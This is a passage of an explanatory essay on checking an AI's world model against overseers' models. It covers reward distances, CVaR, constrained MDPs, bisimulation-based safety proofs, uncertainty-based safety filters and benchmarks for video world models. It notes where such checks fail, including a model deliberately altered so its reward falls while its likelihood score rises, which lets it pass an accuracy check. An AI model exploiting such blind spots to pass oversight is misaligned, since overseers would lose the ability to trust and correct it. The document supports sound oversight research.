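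In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78 and a comparable STARC distance's was 0.86. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes one standard STARC distance, in which 0 means that two reward functions put policies in the same order and 1 means the opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proved a limit like EPIC's for a distance designed for data that cover few of the possible transitions.

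STARC measures regret as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, so it can't replace the two regrets in their original units. In the earlier example of the oil leak, counting the harm to the river reverses the ranking of the two speeds. The standard version of STARC would give a distance of 1, the maximum, although the regrets are only 0.74 and 0.17.

STARC's dependence on transitions causes more trouble when the AI and its overseers disagree about them. For example, one reward function might subtract 10 for each breakdown, and another might subtract 0.1 for each fast step. If 1% of fast steps end in a breakdown in the AI's model, the two penalties are equal on average, and STARC treats the rewards as equivalent, with a distance of zero. If the rate is 5% in the overseers' model, the breakdown penalty is five times as large on average, and the distance may not be zero.

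A similar distance between transition models would have to be zero exactly when the models rank all policies the same way, and bound each side's regret from above and below. None of these papers defines one. Researchers know every change to rewards that preserves the ranking: shaping, rescaling and differences that average out. They have no such list for transitions, where whether a change matters depends on the rewards. Case 2, for example, became a reversal because "slow" earned less.

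The calculations are also harder. Grand-Clément shows that if two models differ only in their rewards, finding the policy with the best average value across them is an ordinary planning problem, because the rewards can be averaged first. If the transitions differ, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Searching for the worst reversal also involves the values of one policy in two models, so there is little reason to expect it to be easier. In a large system, a search that finds no serious reversal is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that none exists.

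## Rare disasters, safety constraints and uncertainty

Regret is calculated from the expected value of policies, so it is the same for a small certain loss and a rare disaster with the same average loss. Suppose one plant loses 1 every year, while another has a 0.1% chance each year of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Both lose 1 a year on average. But in the worst 1% of years, the first plant still loses 1, while the second loses 100 on average, because it loses 1,000 in one in ten of those years.

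This average over the worst outcomes is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. It is a common *risk measure*, a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number. The expected value is also a risk measure, but it does not depend on how widely the outcomes vary.

### Equal averages, different risks

The same problem can arise with the pump. Suppose the pump no longer breaks down for good, but running it fast can reduce the reward in another way. In the AI's model, each fast step causes extra wear that reduces the reward by 0.05. In the overseers' model, each fast step has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a fire that reduces the reward by 1,000. The average reduction is 0.05 per fast step in both models, so "always fast" is worth 9.5 and "always slow" is worth 9.0 in either one. The two models are proper value equivalent for every policy. They even meet the stricter 2020 definition,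 because the Bellman operator uses only the average reward.

In the worst 1% of runs, "always fast" is still worth 9.5 in the AI's model but about −40 in the overseers' model. Fires reduce the value of a run by 0.5 on average, and nearly all of that loss comes from the worst 1% of runs, where it averages 50. A planner that maximises CVaR would therefore choose "fast" in the AI's model and "slow" in the overseers' model. The check for reversals detects this disagreement if we replace each plan's value with its CVaR. The regret is then 0.5 for wrongly overruling the AI and about 49 for wrongly trusting it.

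An engineer may easily miss the difference in simulation. If she ran 10,000 fast steps in the overseers' model, she would have a 61% chance of seeing no fire.

*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that this weakness is general. Its counterexample has one state and two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, while action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. A learned model predicts that both actions always give 0. Every policy has a value of 0 in both the model and the world, so the model is proper value equivalent. With a discount of ½, however, the real return from always choosing b is spread evenly between −2 and 2. A cautious planner should choose a, but the two actions are identical in the model.

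They then show that proper value equivalence guarantees good planning only for risk measures that rank policies by expected value. The proof uses two gambles with the same mean that some other risk measure ranks differently. A model that replaces each gamble with its mean gets every value right, but the risk measure can no longer distinguish the two gambles.

The loss can be large. If a planner cares about the worst share τ of outcomes and rewards lie between −R and R, there are problems in which planning with such a model costs at least

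(1 − τ)R/(1 − γ).

In the counterexample, this is 1.0 for a planner that averages over the worst half of outcomes and 1.98 for one that averages over the worst 1%. More cautious planners can therefore lose more by using a model that matches only the averages.

### Matching more than the average

Kastner and colleagues propose two replacements. The first, *proper distribution equivalence*, requires every policy to have the same distribution of returns in both models. A policy that is optimal in one model under any given risk measure is then optimal in the other under the same risk measure. But a distribution can take infinitely many numbers to describe, so a learning algorithm can only approximate it, and Kastner and colleagues consider this condition impractical to learn.

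*Statistical functional equivalence* is more practical. The designer chooses a list of statistics, such as the mean and the variance, and the models must give the same values for those statistics under every policy. This is enough to plan for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of the chosen statistics. If the list contains only the mean, the condition reduces to proper value equivalence.

The designer must therefore decide in advance which risks matter, and a short list can miss some. For example, mean and variance don't determine CVaR. The plant with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 has the same mean and variance as one that is equally likely to lose about 33 or gain about 31 each year. Over the worst 1% of years, the first plant loses 100 on average and the second loses about 33.

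Kastner and colleagues nevertheless used CVaR to test models trained on the mean and the average square of the return, which together determine the variance. In three small simulated tasks, planning for the worst half of outcomes with these models led to better policies than planning with proper value equivalent models. They also added a model trained on statistics of the return to an existing algorithm for trading options. After 10,000 interactions, this model improved the results for every CVaR level below about 0.8, which covers all but the least cautious planners. A proper value equivalent model did poorly when the planner was very cautious. The advantage of the model trained on return statistics over one trained by maximum likelihood grew when they added irrelevant features.

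The training loss for larger problems compares the statistics at one real next state with those at one next state drawn from the model. If the model is stochastic, this is the same kind of one-sample loss that Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues later found to favour models that are too certain. This would be especially harmful here, because such a model is likely to leave out rare bad outcomes.

*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to learn how a policy's future visits to states vary from run to run, separately from any reward. The policy's risk can then be evaluated under a new reward function without further training. Overseers could use this to add a penalty for a harm that nobody had considered earlier, such as oil in the river, provided that the learned states distinguish a leak into the river from one into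 the tray.

### When harm has a limit

When there is no agreed way to weigh a harm against earnings, the overseers may limit the harm instead, for example by capping the amount of oil in the river. A *constrained Markov decision process* models this situation with one or more cost functions alongside the usual reward, each with a limit on its expected discounted total. The agent must earn as much reward as it can within these limits.

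Each cost function then needs its own equivalence condition. If we subtract harm from earnings, two models can give the same result even though their values for both earnings and harm differ. Suppose "fast" earns 9.2 and causes 0.2 of harm in the AI's model, and earns 9.5 and causes 0.5 of harm in the overseers' model. The difference is 9.0 in both, but if the limit on harm is 0.3, running fast is allowed only under the AI's model. *SafeDreamer* (2023) keeps rewards and costs separate, using a world model that predicts both, along with the long-run total of each.

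A small disagreement close to a limit can matter more than a large one far from it. Return to the pump that can fail for good, and suppose a regulator allows at most a 10% chance that it fails before the plant closes. Under "always fast" this chance is

p/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)),

which reaches 10% when p is about 1.1%. If the AI's model puts p at 1.0% and the overseers' model puts it at 1.2%, both rates are below break-even. "Fast" therefore earns more than "slow" in both models, and a comparison of earnings finds no reversal. But the chance of failure is 9.2% in the AI's model and 10.8% in the overseers', so only the AI's model permits "always fast". In Case 2 the failure rates are 75 times further apart, but the chances of failure are 34% and 71%, so neither model permits it. Overseers should therefore compare each model's predicted cost with the limit as well as with the other model's prediction.

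A limit of this kind can also make a random policy optimal. With p at 1.2%, the best permitted policy that depends only on the pump's current state runs the pump fast on about 92% of steps, chosen at random. This satisfies the regulator because the limit only restricts how often failures happen on average, but the pump still has a 10% chance of failing before the plant closes.

Staying strictly within a limit takes more data than staying roughly within it. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculate how many simulated transitions an agent needs when it estimates a model and then plans with it. Let H be the effective horizon and ε the acceptable loss of reward. If the agent may also exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of samples grows as

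|S||A|H³/ε²,

the same as with no limit at all. If it may not exceed the limit at all, the number grows as

|S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²),

where ζ is how far the safest policy stays inside the limit. At the pump, "always slow" never fails, so ζ is 0.10. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the strict requirement could then take 10,000 times as many samples in the hardest problems with the same horizon and margin. To meet it, the algorithm plans against a tighter limit than the real one, which leaves room for errors in the model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) finds a similar gap for agents that must learn by acting in the environment and can't query a simulator.

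To rule out an event altogether, engineers use a different kind of value. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the version used in robot safety filters, which check a planned action and override it if it looks dangerous:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Here l is a safety margin that is negative in a failed state. V is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible, so high margins at other times can't offset a low one. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

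The formula assumes that each action has only one possible result. For the pump, we can use the worst possible result instead. "Fast" then fails the test in all the models of Cases 1 and 2, because a 1% chance of failure counts the same as a 20% chance. If the pump must never fail, the two sides agree on the decision in both cases. They would disagree only if the probability of failure were exactly zero in one model.

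### Agreement in one direction

To prove that something never happens, the overseers can use a model that differs from the AI's, but it must allow every behaviour that can really occur. It may also allow behaviours that can't. If none of the behaviours it allows leads to an accident, none of the real ones does either. Engineers call such a model an *over-approximation*.

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, give a way to measure this kind of agreement. In their systems, each state has a set of possible next states, without probabilities. One system *simulates* another if it can match every step the other takes with a step that produces the same observation. It can then reach every observation the other can reach. Two systems are *bisimilar* if this matching works in both directions.

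Exact matches are too much to ask of measured quantities such as temperature. Girard and Pappas therefore allow the observations to differ by up to a tolerance δ at every step. This gives *approximate simulation* in one direction and *approximate bisimulation* in both. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) states the consequence for safety in a related setting. If system 1 and system 2 are approximately bisimilar, then

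Reach(system 1) ⊆ everything within δ of Reach(system 2),

where Reach is the set of observations that a system can produce. So if everything system 2 can reach is more than δ away from the unsafe region, system 1 is safe.

Suppose the pump's bearings stay between 60 and 80 degrees in the overseers' model, and the overseers have shown that the model approximately simulates the real pump to within 5 degrees. The real bearings must then stay between 55 and 85 degrees. This proves that the pump is safe if the bearings are dangerous only from 90 degrees upwards. If they are dangerous from 83 degrees, the pump may still be safe, but this range doesn't prove it.

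Now suppose the AI's model predicts temperatures between 65 and 75 degrees. A two-way distance between the predicted ranges is 5 degrees, because the overseers' model allows temperatures that the AI's model doesn't. The one-way distance from the AI's model to the overseers' is 0, because the overseers' model already allows every temperature the AI's model predicts. This difference doesn't undermine a safety proof. If the AI's model instead allowed 95 degrees, the overseers would have to investigate before relying on their own model. They should therefore look for outcomes that the AI's model allows and their own excludes. Finding none is reassuring but not conclusive, since both models may leave out the same real event.

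Computing every state a system can reach is infeasible for most systems with infinitely many states. Girard and Pappas prove that the one-way distance between the reachable sets is at most the simulation distance, which is at most the bisimulation distance. An upper bound on either the simulation or the bisimulation distance is therefore enough for a safety proof. Girard and Pappas also show that the guarantees carry over when systems are combined, so engineers can approximate a pump and its valve separately.

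The bisimulation distance used earlier for Markov decision processes weights outcomes by their probability and discounts the future, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire adds little to it. In these verification distances, a possible fire counts in full, however unlikely or distant it is. This suits a proof that something never happens, but if the difference between two systems keeps growing, it will eventually exceed any tolerance.

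### How detailed must the overseers' model be?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes over-approximation in a general approach to AI safety. The world model in this approach should cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many outcomes. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting where people use the AI require, so it doesn't have to model the whole world.

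The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A system at level 0 has no explicit world model. At level 1, the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts fully audit models of cause and effect, and at level 4, the models are formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Different parts of a system can be at different levels. For example, a system might have a rigorous model of a sensor and a weaker model of its users.

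People are especially hard to model. The paper suggests listing the ways a person might behave and checking that the system is safe under each, without estimating how likely they are. For the pump, the verifier could treat an operator opening the valve as possible at any moment. This avoids predicting the operator, but it may rule out plans that would be safe with any sensible operator.

Researchers disagree about whether such models are feasible. One objection is that existing engineering tools already handle the simple cases, and that in the others the world model would have to predict about as well as the AI it is supposed to check. The usual reply is that the model needs detail only where the specification requires it. To check that an AI's new drugs aren't poisonous, we would need a detailed model of the human body but not of the economy. Even that much detail would be hard to get. *Towards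 Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

Another objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic to model accurately. The paper gives three replies.

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
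- An AI that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably would need accurate predictions itself, so accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

This is demanding, because under the formula an error rate of 0.1% per step guarantees a 90% probability of safety over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The argument from dangerous AIs is also weaker than it seems, because people may not be able to read or audit an accurate model inside an AI.

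Over-approximation lets the overseers use a less detailed model, but it can rule out safe actions. Without knowing anything about the drains, they could assume that any failed pump might leak into the river. But if a river leak must never happen, they would then have to forbid running any pump fast. A map of the drains might show that some pumps can leak only into a tray, so those pumps could run fast. Detailed models seem most worthwhile where a cautious assumption would forbid something valuable.

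A safety proof also holds only under the conditions it assumes. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for particular weather and sensor conditions. If visibility drops, the vehicle must detect the change and work out whether it can still drive safely. Zou observes that current world models are good at prediction but usually don't represent such operating limits. Overseers therefore need to check that the assumptions still hold while the system is running, even if the proof was correct.

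### Using the model's own uncertainty as a warning

Building an over-approximation takes work, so it would be convenient to use a learned model's own predictions to find where it might be dangerously wrong. A common method is to train several copies of the model from different starting points and measure how much their predictions differ.

The strongest case for using this disagreement comes from *offline* learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't gather more. If its model overestimates how good an action is, the agent can't find out before it acts. Two methods published in 2020 address this by keeping the agent close to what the data cover. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, treats unfamiliar situations as if they led to a very bad state that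 the agent can't leave.

In Case 1, subtracting a penalty of just 0.02 from the reward for each fast step changes the choice, because "fast" then falls below "slow" in the AI's model. A penalty of about 0.248 would lower the value of "fast" in the AI's model to 6.90, the same as in the overseers' model. In general, if the penalty is at least as large as the one-step error at every step, the model never overestimates a policy. But a penalty based on disagreement between copies of a model may not be large enough, because copies trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

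*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies a robot whose training data contain no examples of it entering a dangerous region, so uncertainty is a natural warning sign. In other cases, the dangerous situations resemble the training data. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested a simulated robot in a ten-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot sensed its surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, but had no direct information about how the obstacles moved.

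Wang trained four kinds of world model on the same 200 episodes and used the same planner with each. Their average squared prediction errors ranged from 0.72 to 1.47, yet three of the models earned statistically equivalent rewards. One proposed explanation is that hidden facts about the arena shift the predicted costs of all plans by similar amounts, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged. The fourth model, an ensemble of three networks, predicted better than the least accurate model, but the planner collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble, compared with 14% with the least accurate model.

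Next, Wang kept the model and planner fixed and penalised plans for different signs of risk. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

| Weight of the penalty | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Closest lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made collisions more common, while every signal tied to obstacles or past collisions made them less common. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and it was slightly negative near moving obstacles. A moving obstacle's path was easy to predict once the robot had seen the obstacle, so the model's uncertainty was low where a collision was likely. The penalty steered the robot away from open areas that were hard to predict and towards narrow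 gaps between obstacles.

The experiment is better evidence that uncertainty didn't help than that it did harm. The rise from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, and the reported significance test compares uncertainty with the collision predictor rather than with no penalty. The 26% starting rate also doesn't match any of the four models in the earlier comparison, which collided in 12%, 14%, 18% and 38% of episodes. The lidar signal had a large advantage because it used the obstacles' observed positions, and a collision means getting too close to an obstacle.

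Wang limits the conclusion to tasks where the agent can't observe everything that matters and where costs change abruptly, as they do at the edge of an obstacle. When the agent can observe everything and the system changes smoothly, more accurate models tend to lead to better plans, and uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly. The lidar signals would also have to be redesigned for other kinds of task. Wang recommends testing a warning signal on recorded outcomes before using it. Uncertainty would have failed that test here, since it scored 0.60 at identifying collisions, where 0.5 is chance, while the learned predictor scored 0.97.

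This test requires examples of the harm. The collision predictor learned from about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision. A plant that has never had a fire has no such examples of fires. A model may also miss a rare event. The learned model in the next section, for example, never learns the key pickup.

A warning signal trained on outcomes also depends on what the world model's internal code retains. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study filters whose only inputs are this code and the proposed action. They group similar codes and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. Such a filter can avoid every recorded hazard only by refusing every action in the cells where hazards occurred. They prove that a filter that avoids every recorded hazard must refuse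 at least the *overlap*, which is the share of safe actions that fall in those cells.

Suppose the records hold 900 safe fast runs by smooth pumps, and 60 safe and 40 unsafe fast runs by vibrating pumps. If the code keeps the vibration, the filter has to refuse fast runs only for vibrating pumps. The overlap is then about 6%, because 60 of the 960 safe runs share a cell with unsafe ones. If the code drops the vibration, all the runs fall into one cell and the overlap is 100%. In a visual navigation task, Mootz and colleagues found the lowest overlap when they trained a separate encoder on safety labels and left the world model unchanged. That filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

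The overseers set each filter's threshold from recorded hazards to limit the chance of accepting a new hazard. To limit that chance to 1%, they need at least 99 recorded hazards, and future hazards must resemble the recorded ones. If a fire has a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting at each fast step, recording 99 fires would take about two million fast steps. For disasters this rare and severe, the overseers would do better to use a model that includes the possibility of fire from the start.

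## Do decision-based measures predict how well a model plans?

The pump is so simple that researchers can calculate every measure exactly and compare it with the regret. For robots and games, they have to run experiments. They score several models, let a planner use each one, and check whether the models with better scores produce better results.

### Accurate models that control badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Maximum-likelihood training does not use the reward that the planner later maximises, so a higher likelihood does not necessarily lead to a higher reward.

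Researchers trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running cheetah, both standard simulated tasks. For each model, they recorded the likelihood on three sets of data and the average reward a planner earned with the model over ten attempts. On data from expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. On data covering the whole range of states, there was no clear trend. A planner visits only a small part of that range, so the likelihood on this data mostly measures how well the model predicts in states the planner never reaches.

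Accuracy and planning performance also diverged during training. On the cart task, the planner's reward peaked and then fell while the model's accuracy on held-out data was still slowly improving, so choosing the most accurate version would have produced a worse controller than choosing an earlier one.

Lambert and colleagues then sabotaged a good model by adjusting only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176, close to the maximum of about 180, to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Anyone choosing between the two models by likelihood would have picked the sabotaged one. The attack shows that a small change to a good model's parameters can produce such a model, but not that ordinary training does.

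Their proposed remedy was to give more weight to training data near the best path through the task, which helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because the planner sometimes strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best path in advance, which would usually make the model unnecessary.

### Moving the error while keeping its size

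The cart and cheetah experiments show that a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it plans, but they don't show whether a decision-based measure would be a better one. Wang and colleagues tested this directly in their gridworld with the key, the door and the colour marker.

The agent has 60 steps to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six of them matter: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are the colour marker, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two distractors that move at random.

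The board is small enough to solve exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted each number by how much the optimal value changes, on average, when that number alone changes. The agent's horizontal position got a weight of 0.29, the door got 0.10, and the six irrelevant numbers got zero. The *decision-relevant prediction error* is the weighted squared error, averaged over ten predicted steps:

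average over t = 1 to 10 of Σ w_j × (predicted s_j − actual s_j)², summing over the twelve numbers j.

Giving all twelve numbers the same weight turns this into the total error.

The comparison covered 55 models. Seven were neural networks trained on recorded play. The other 48 used the true rules of the world with random noise added, and the amount of noise was set separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. Error could therefore be shifted between the two kinds of numbers while the total stayed nearly fixed.

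Across all 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and planning success was −0.25. For decision-relevant error it was −0.84, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises. Two of the models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The model with all its added noise in the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time, as often as a perfect model. The other, with most of its error in the relevant numbers, succeeded 37% of the time.

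The table groups the noisy models by the amount of noise in their relevant numbers, measured in board squares. Each row covers six models with different amounts of noise in their irrelevant numbers.

| Noise in relevant numbers | Decision-relevant error | Total error, lowest to highest | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 to 1.864 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.030 to 1.874 | 97% |
| 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.041 to 1.885 | 93% |
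| 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.059 to 1.903 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.120 | 0.081 to 1.924 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 0.171 | 0.106 to 1.950 | 46% |
| 0.35 | 0.235 | 0.138 to 1.982 | 37% |

Small relevant errors don't reduce success because the planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest square. Success drops quickly once errors are large enough to put the agent or the key in the wrong square. Similarly, an error in p is harmless unless it moves the estimate across the pump's break-even rate of 1.2%.

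The experiment's design guaranteed part of this result, because the planner judges a predicted state only by its six relevant numbers and noise in the other six could not affect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant facts by definition. Their empirical finding is how badly total error ranks the models. They also warn that a planner with a learned reward model might respond to details treated here as irrelevant, which would make them relevant.

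The correlation is strong on the board, although a similar measure fails on the pump. The squared error in the probability that the pump keeps working is 0.0016 in Case 1 and 0.0225 in Case 2, so the harmless disagreement again has the larger error. The likely reason is that an agent on the board makes a dozen or more choices in each episode, some of them close calls. Larger errors lead to more bad choices, so the average error predicts the success rate. The pump involves only one choice, and the size of an error doesn't show whether it moves the probability across the break-even point.

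Wang and colleagues also tried the squared difference between the true values of the predicted and actual states, a measure much like the value-weighted error. On the 48 noisy models it did as well as decision-relevant error, with a correlation of −0.98. But it requires the exact optimal value function, which is seldom available outside small problems.

### A new task changes which errors hurt

Wang and colleagues made two more models to test whether relevance depends on the task. One had noise in the colour marker, and the other had equally strong noise in the flipping bit. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task.

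In the second task, where the marker distinguishes the real goal from a hazard, the model with noise in the flipping bit still succeeded 97% of the time. The model with noise in the marker fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower (0.310 against 0.333). It failed in 43 of 240 episodes, and in 35 of those the agent walked into the hazard. Decision-relevant error, recalculated for this task, was 0.214 for the model with noise in the marker and zero for the other.

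The planner's search depth also matters. When Wang and colleagues had the planner search one, two or four steps ahead, relevant noise did more harm in deeper searches, while irrelevant noise did none at any depth. A score obtained with a shallow search may therefore not apply to the same model in a deeper one.

Errors of the same size can also have different effects depending on how strongly they are correlated from step to step. With relevant noise at 0.25, success was 67% with independent errors, 48% with moderately correlated errors and 74% with strongly correlated errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that replanning from the true state at every step offsets part of a lasting error, but success did not consistently rise or fall as correlation increased.

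### Where decision-relevant error fails

The results for the seven trained networks are much less encouraging. All seven were trained on a mix of expert and random play, but they differed in the amount of data and in which errors training penalised most.

| Training | Success | Total error | Decision-relevant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 79% | 0.128 | 0.043 |
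| Equal weights, 20,000 transitions | 75% | 0.145 | 0.076 |
| Equal weights, 12,000 transitions | 70% | 0.355 | 0.383 |
| Equal weights, 4,000 transitions | 47% | 0.187 | 0.125 |
| Less weight on relevant numbers | 40% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| More weight on relevant numbers | 35% | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Relevant numbers only | 4% | 0.102 | 0.011 |

The two measures rank these networks in the same order, which predicts success poorly. Error has a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to do slightly better. Seven networks are too few to establish that pattern, but the strong overall correlation clearly comes from the 48 artificial models.

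The network with the lowest decision-relevant error almost never reached the goal. Its training ignored the irrelevant numbers, so nothing constrained its predictions for them. When the network fed those predictions back in to look further ahead, it was soon working from states unlike any in its training data. Numbers that don't affect the reward can still affect how a neural network behaves, which is a practical problem for anyone hoping to save capacity by discarding everything the overseers classify as irrelevant.

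A separate network failed for another reason. It had learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included a key pickup. At pickup, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", well below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan through the door therefore appeared bound to fail, and the agent wandered on the near side of the wall and never succeeded. Yet the network's average error for "carrying" was 0.070, lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on balanced data, because pickups are so rare that they barely affect the average. The loss that worked best for the seven networks gave extra weight to these events, which suggests checking critical events one by one. For the pump, an engineer would test breakdown predictions separately from the many steps on which nothing happens.

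Measuring decision-relevant error also requires someone to specify what is relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to learn this from data by estimating a value function with a neural network and measuring how much its output changed when they altered each number. This method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers. An error measure built from those weights correlated at −0.24 with success, no better than total error. People who don't already know which facts matter can't yet rely on an algorithm to find them.

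When people supply the list, some mistakes in it matter more than others. Adding the colour marker to the relevant numbers weakened the correlation on the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers made no difference, even when only "carrying the key" remained, because the design gave all six relevant numbers the same amount of noise, so any one of them could stand in for the rest. In a real system, the omitted fact might be the one the model gets wrong, such as where leaking oil goes. Overseers would do better to report the error for each fact separately than to shorten the list until a single score looks good.

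### From convincing video to better decisions

Many newer world models take a robot's camera image and a proposed action and generate video of the predicted result. Yu and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate these models and sorted the evidence into eight ordered levels. The right-hand column applies each level to an imaginary video model of the pump.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | For a video model of the pump |
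|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | The footage looks real |
| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | It matches recordings of the pump |
| L2 | Agreement with the instruction | It shows the pump at the requested speed |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Parts don't pass through each other |
| L4 | Response to actions | Switching to "fast" changes the failure rate correctly |
| L5 | Rewards and outcomes | It predicts earnings and breakdowns |
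| L6 | Ranking of policies | It puts "fast" and "slow" in the right order |
| L7 | Improvement of policies | A controller that plans with it earns more |

A model trained only on recordings of slow running could do well on L0 to L3. Yu and colleagues regard L4 as the first level that distinguishes a model for decisions from a video generator. They caution against treating the ladder as a single scale, because a model that predicts no images can still plan well.

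The survey covered roughly forty papers whose models were meant to support decisions, and counted a paper at a level only if it reported a number for that level. Most of the evidence was at L1 (how closely the video matched recordings) and L7 (how well the final robot performed), with little in between. Without the levels in between, a paper can't show how much of a robot's success is due to the world model and how much to the reward model, the training method or the data. Only about a dozen papers tested whether the model ranked policies correctly. The count relies on the metrics in the survey's tables, so individual figures could change, but the gap between L1 and L7 and the other levels is large.

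In studies that measure both, a world model's video quality often doesn't match its usefulness. Yu and colleagues cite WorldArena, a benchmark that compares sixteen video metrics with tests of how well models generate training data, evaluate policies and plan actions. The models that ranked highest on the video metrics did not rank highest on these tests. RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos into robot actions, also found that video quality did not reliably predict whether the actions worked.

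Khose, Zhang and colleagues compared five video models on robot manipulation and found that standard video metrics missed the failures that determine whether a robot trained on the footage succeeds. No single vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, could reliably judge whether the robot in a video had completed its task. Different vision-language models had opposite biases, and combining their judgments didn't cancel the biases out.

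Some newer benchmarks measure decisions directly. Reka's *WorldModelGym* is designed to score a model by how useful it is for choosing actions. According to API Evangelist's *World Model Gym* (2026), it covers more than 100 test tracks, including Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and uses a form of regret as the score. In June 2026, Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang reported prediction and decision quality separately for models trained on recorded visual data. Wang and colleagues point out that such a comparison is observational, so it can't isolate the effect of moving error from one part of the state to another.

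### Ranking robot policies inside a video model

Testing policies on real robots is slow and can break things, so a world model that ranked policies correctly would be useful. *WorldGym* (Yang, 2025) describes a video model built for this purpose. The model starts from a real robot's first camera frame and generates the frames that follow as a policy chooses actions. A vision-language model then labels the generated video as a success or failure. Repeating this many times gives a success rate for each policy, which researchers can compare with its rate on real robots.

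The Gemini Robotics Team did a similar study in 2025 with a simulator based on Google's Veo video model. According to Yu and colleagues, the team compared policies in ordinary and unfamiliar conditions and searched the simulator for unsafe behaviour. The team measured agreement numerically for the policy comparisons but reported the safety findings qualitatively. A good score for ranking policies by task success would not show how often the simulator misses a dangerous action.

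These studies generally report a *Pearson correlation*, which measures how closely the success rates in the model and in reality follow a straight line. The correlation can be high even when the model makes the one mistake that affects the decision. Suppose that in Case 1 the pump's owner has four options and the overseers' model matches reality.

| Option | Value in the AI's model | Value in the overseers' model |
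|---|---|---|
| Scrap the pump | 0 | 0 |
| Sell it for 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Always slow | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Always fast | 9.17 | 6.90 |

The correlation is 0.97 and the AI's model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but the AI still picks "fast" and loses 2.10. Including obviously bad options raised the score without making the choice safer.

Another common measure, *mean maximum rank violation*, averages the worst ranking mistake for each policy. Yu and colleagues define this as the largest number of places by which the model ranks the policy below one that is actually worse. Here the model ranks "slow" one place below "fast" and the other options score zero, so the average is 0.25. The measure detects the reversal but counts only places, so a one-place mistake that makes the outcome worse by 2.10 scores the same as one that makes it worse by 0.01.

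Yu and colleagues propose counting a model's results at L4 to L7 towards an overall score only if the model passes certain tests. One of their example thresholds is 75% accuracy in ranking pairs of policies, which the AI's model of the pump would pass with 83%. They present these thresholds as illustrations that each field should adapt. For safety, it would make sense to test the regret of the top choice as well.

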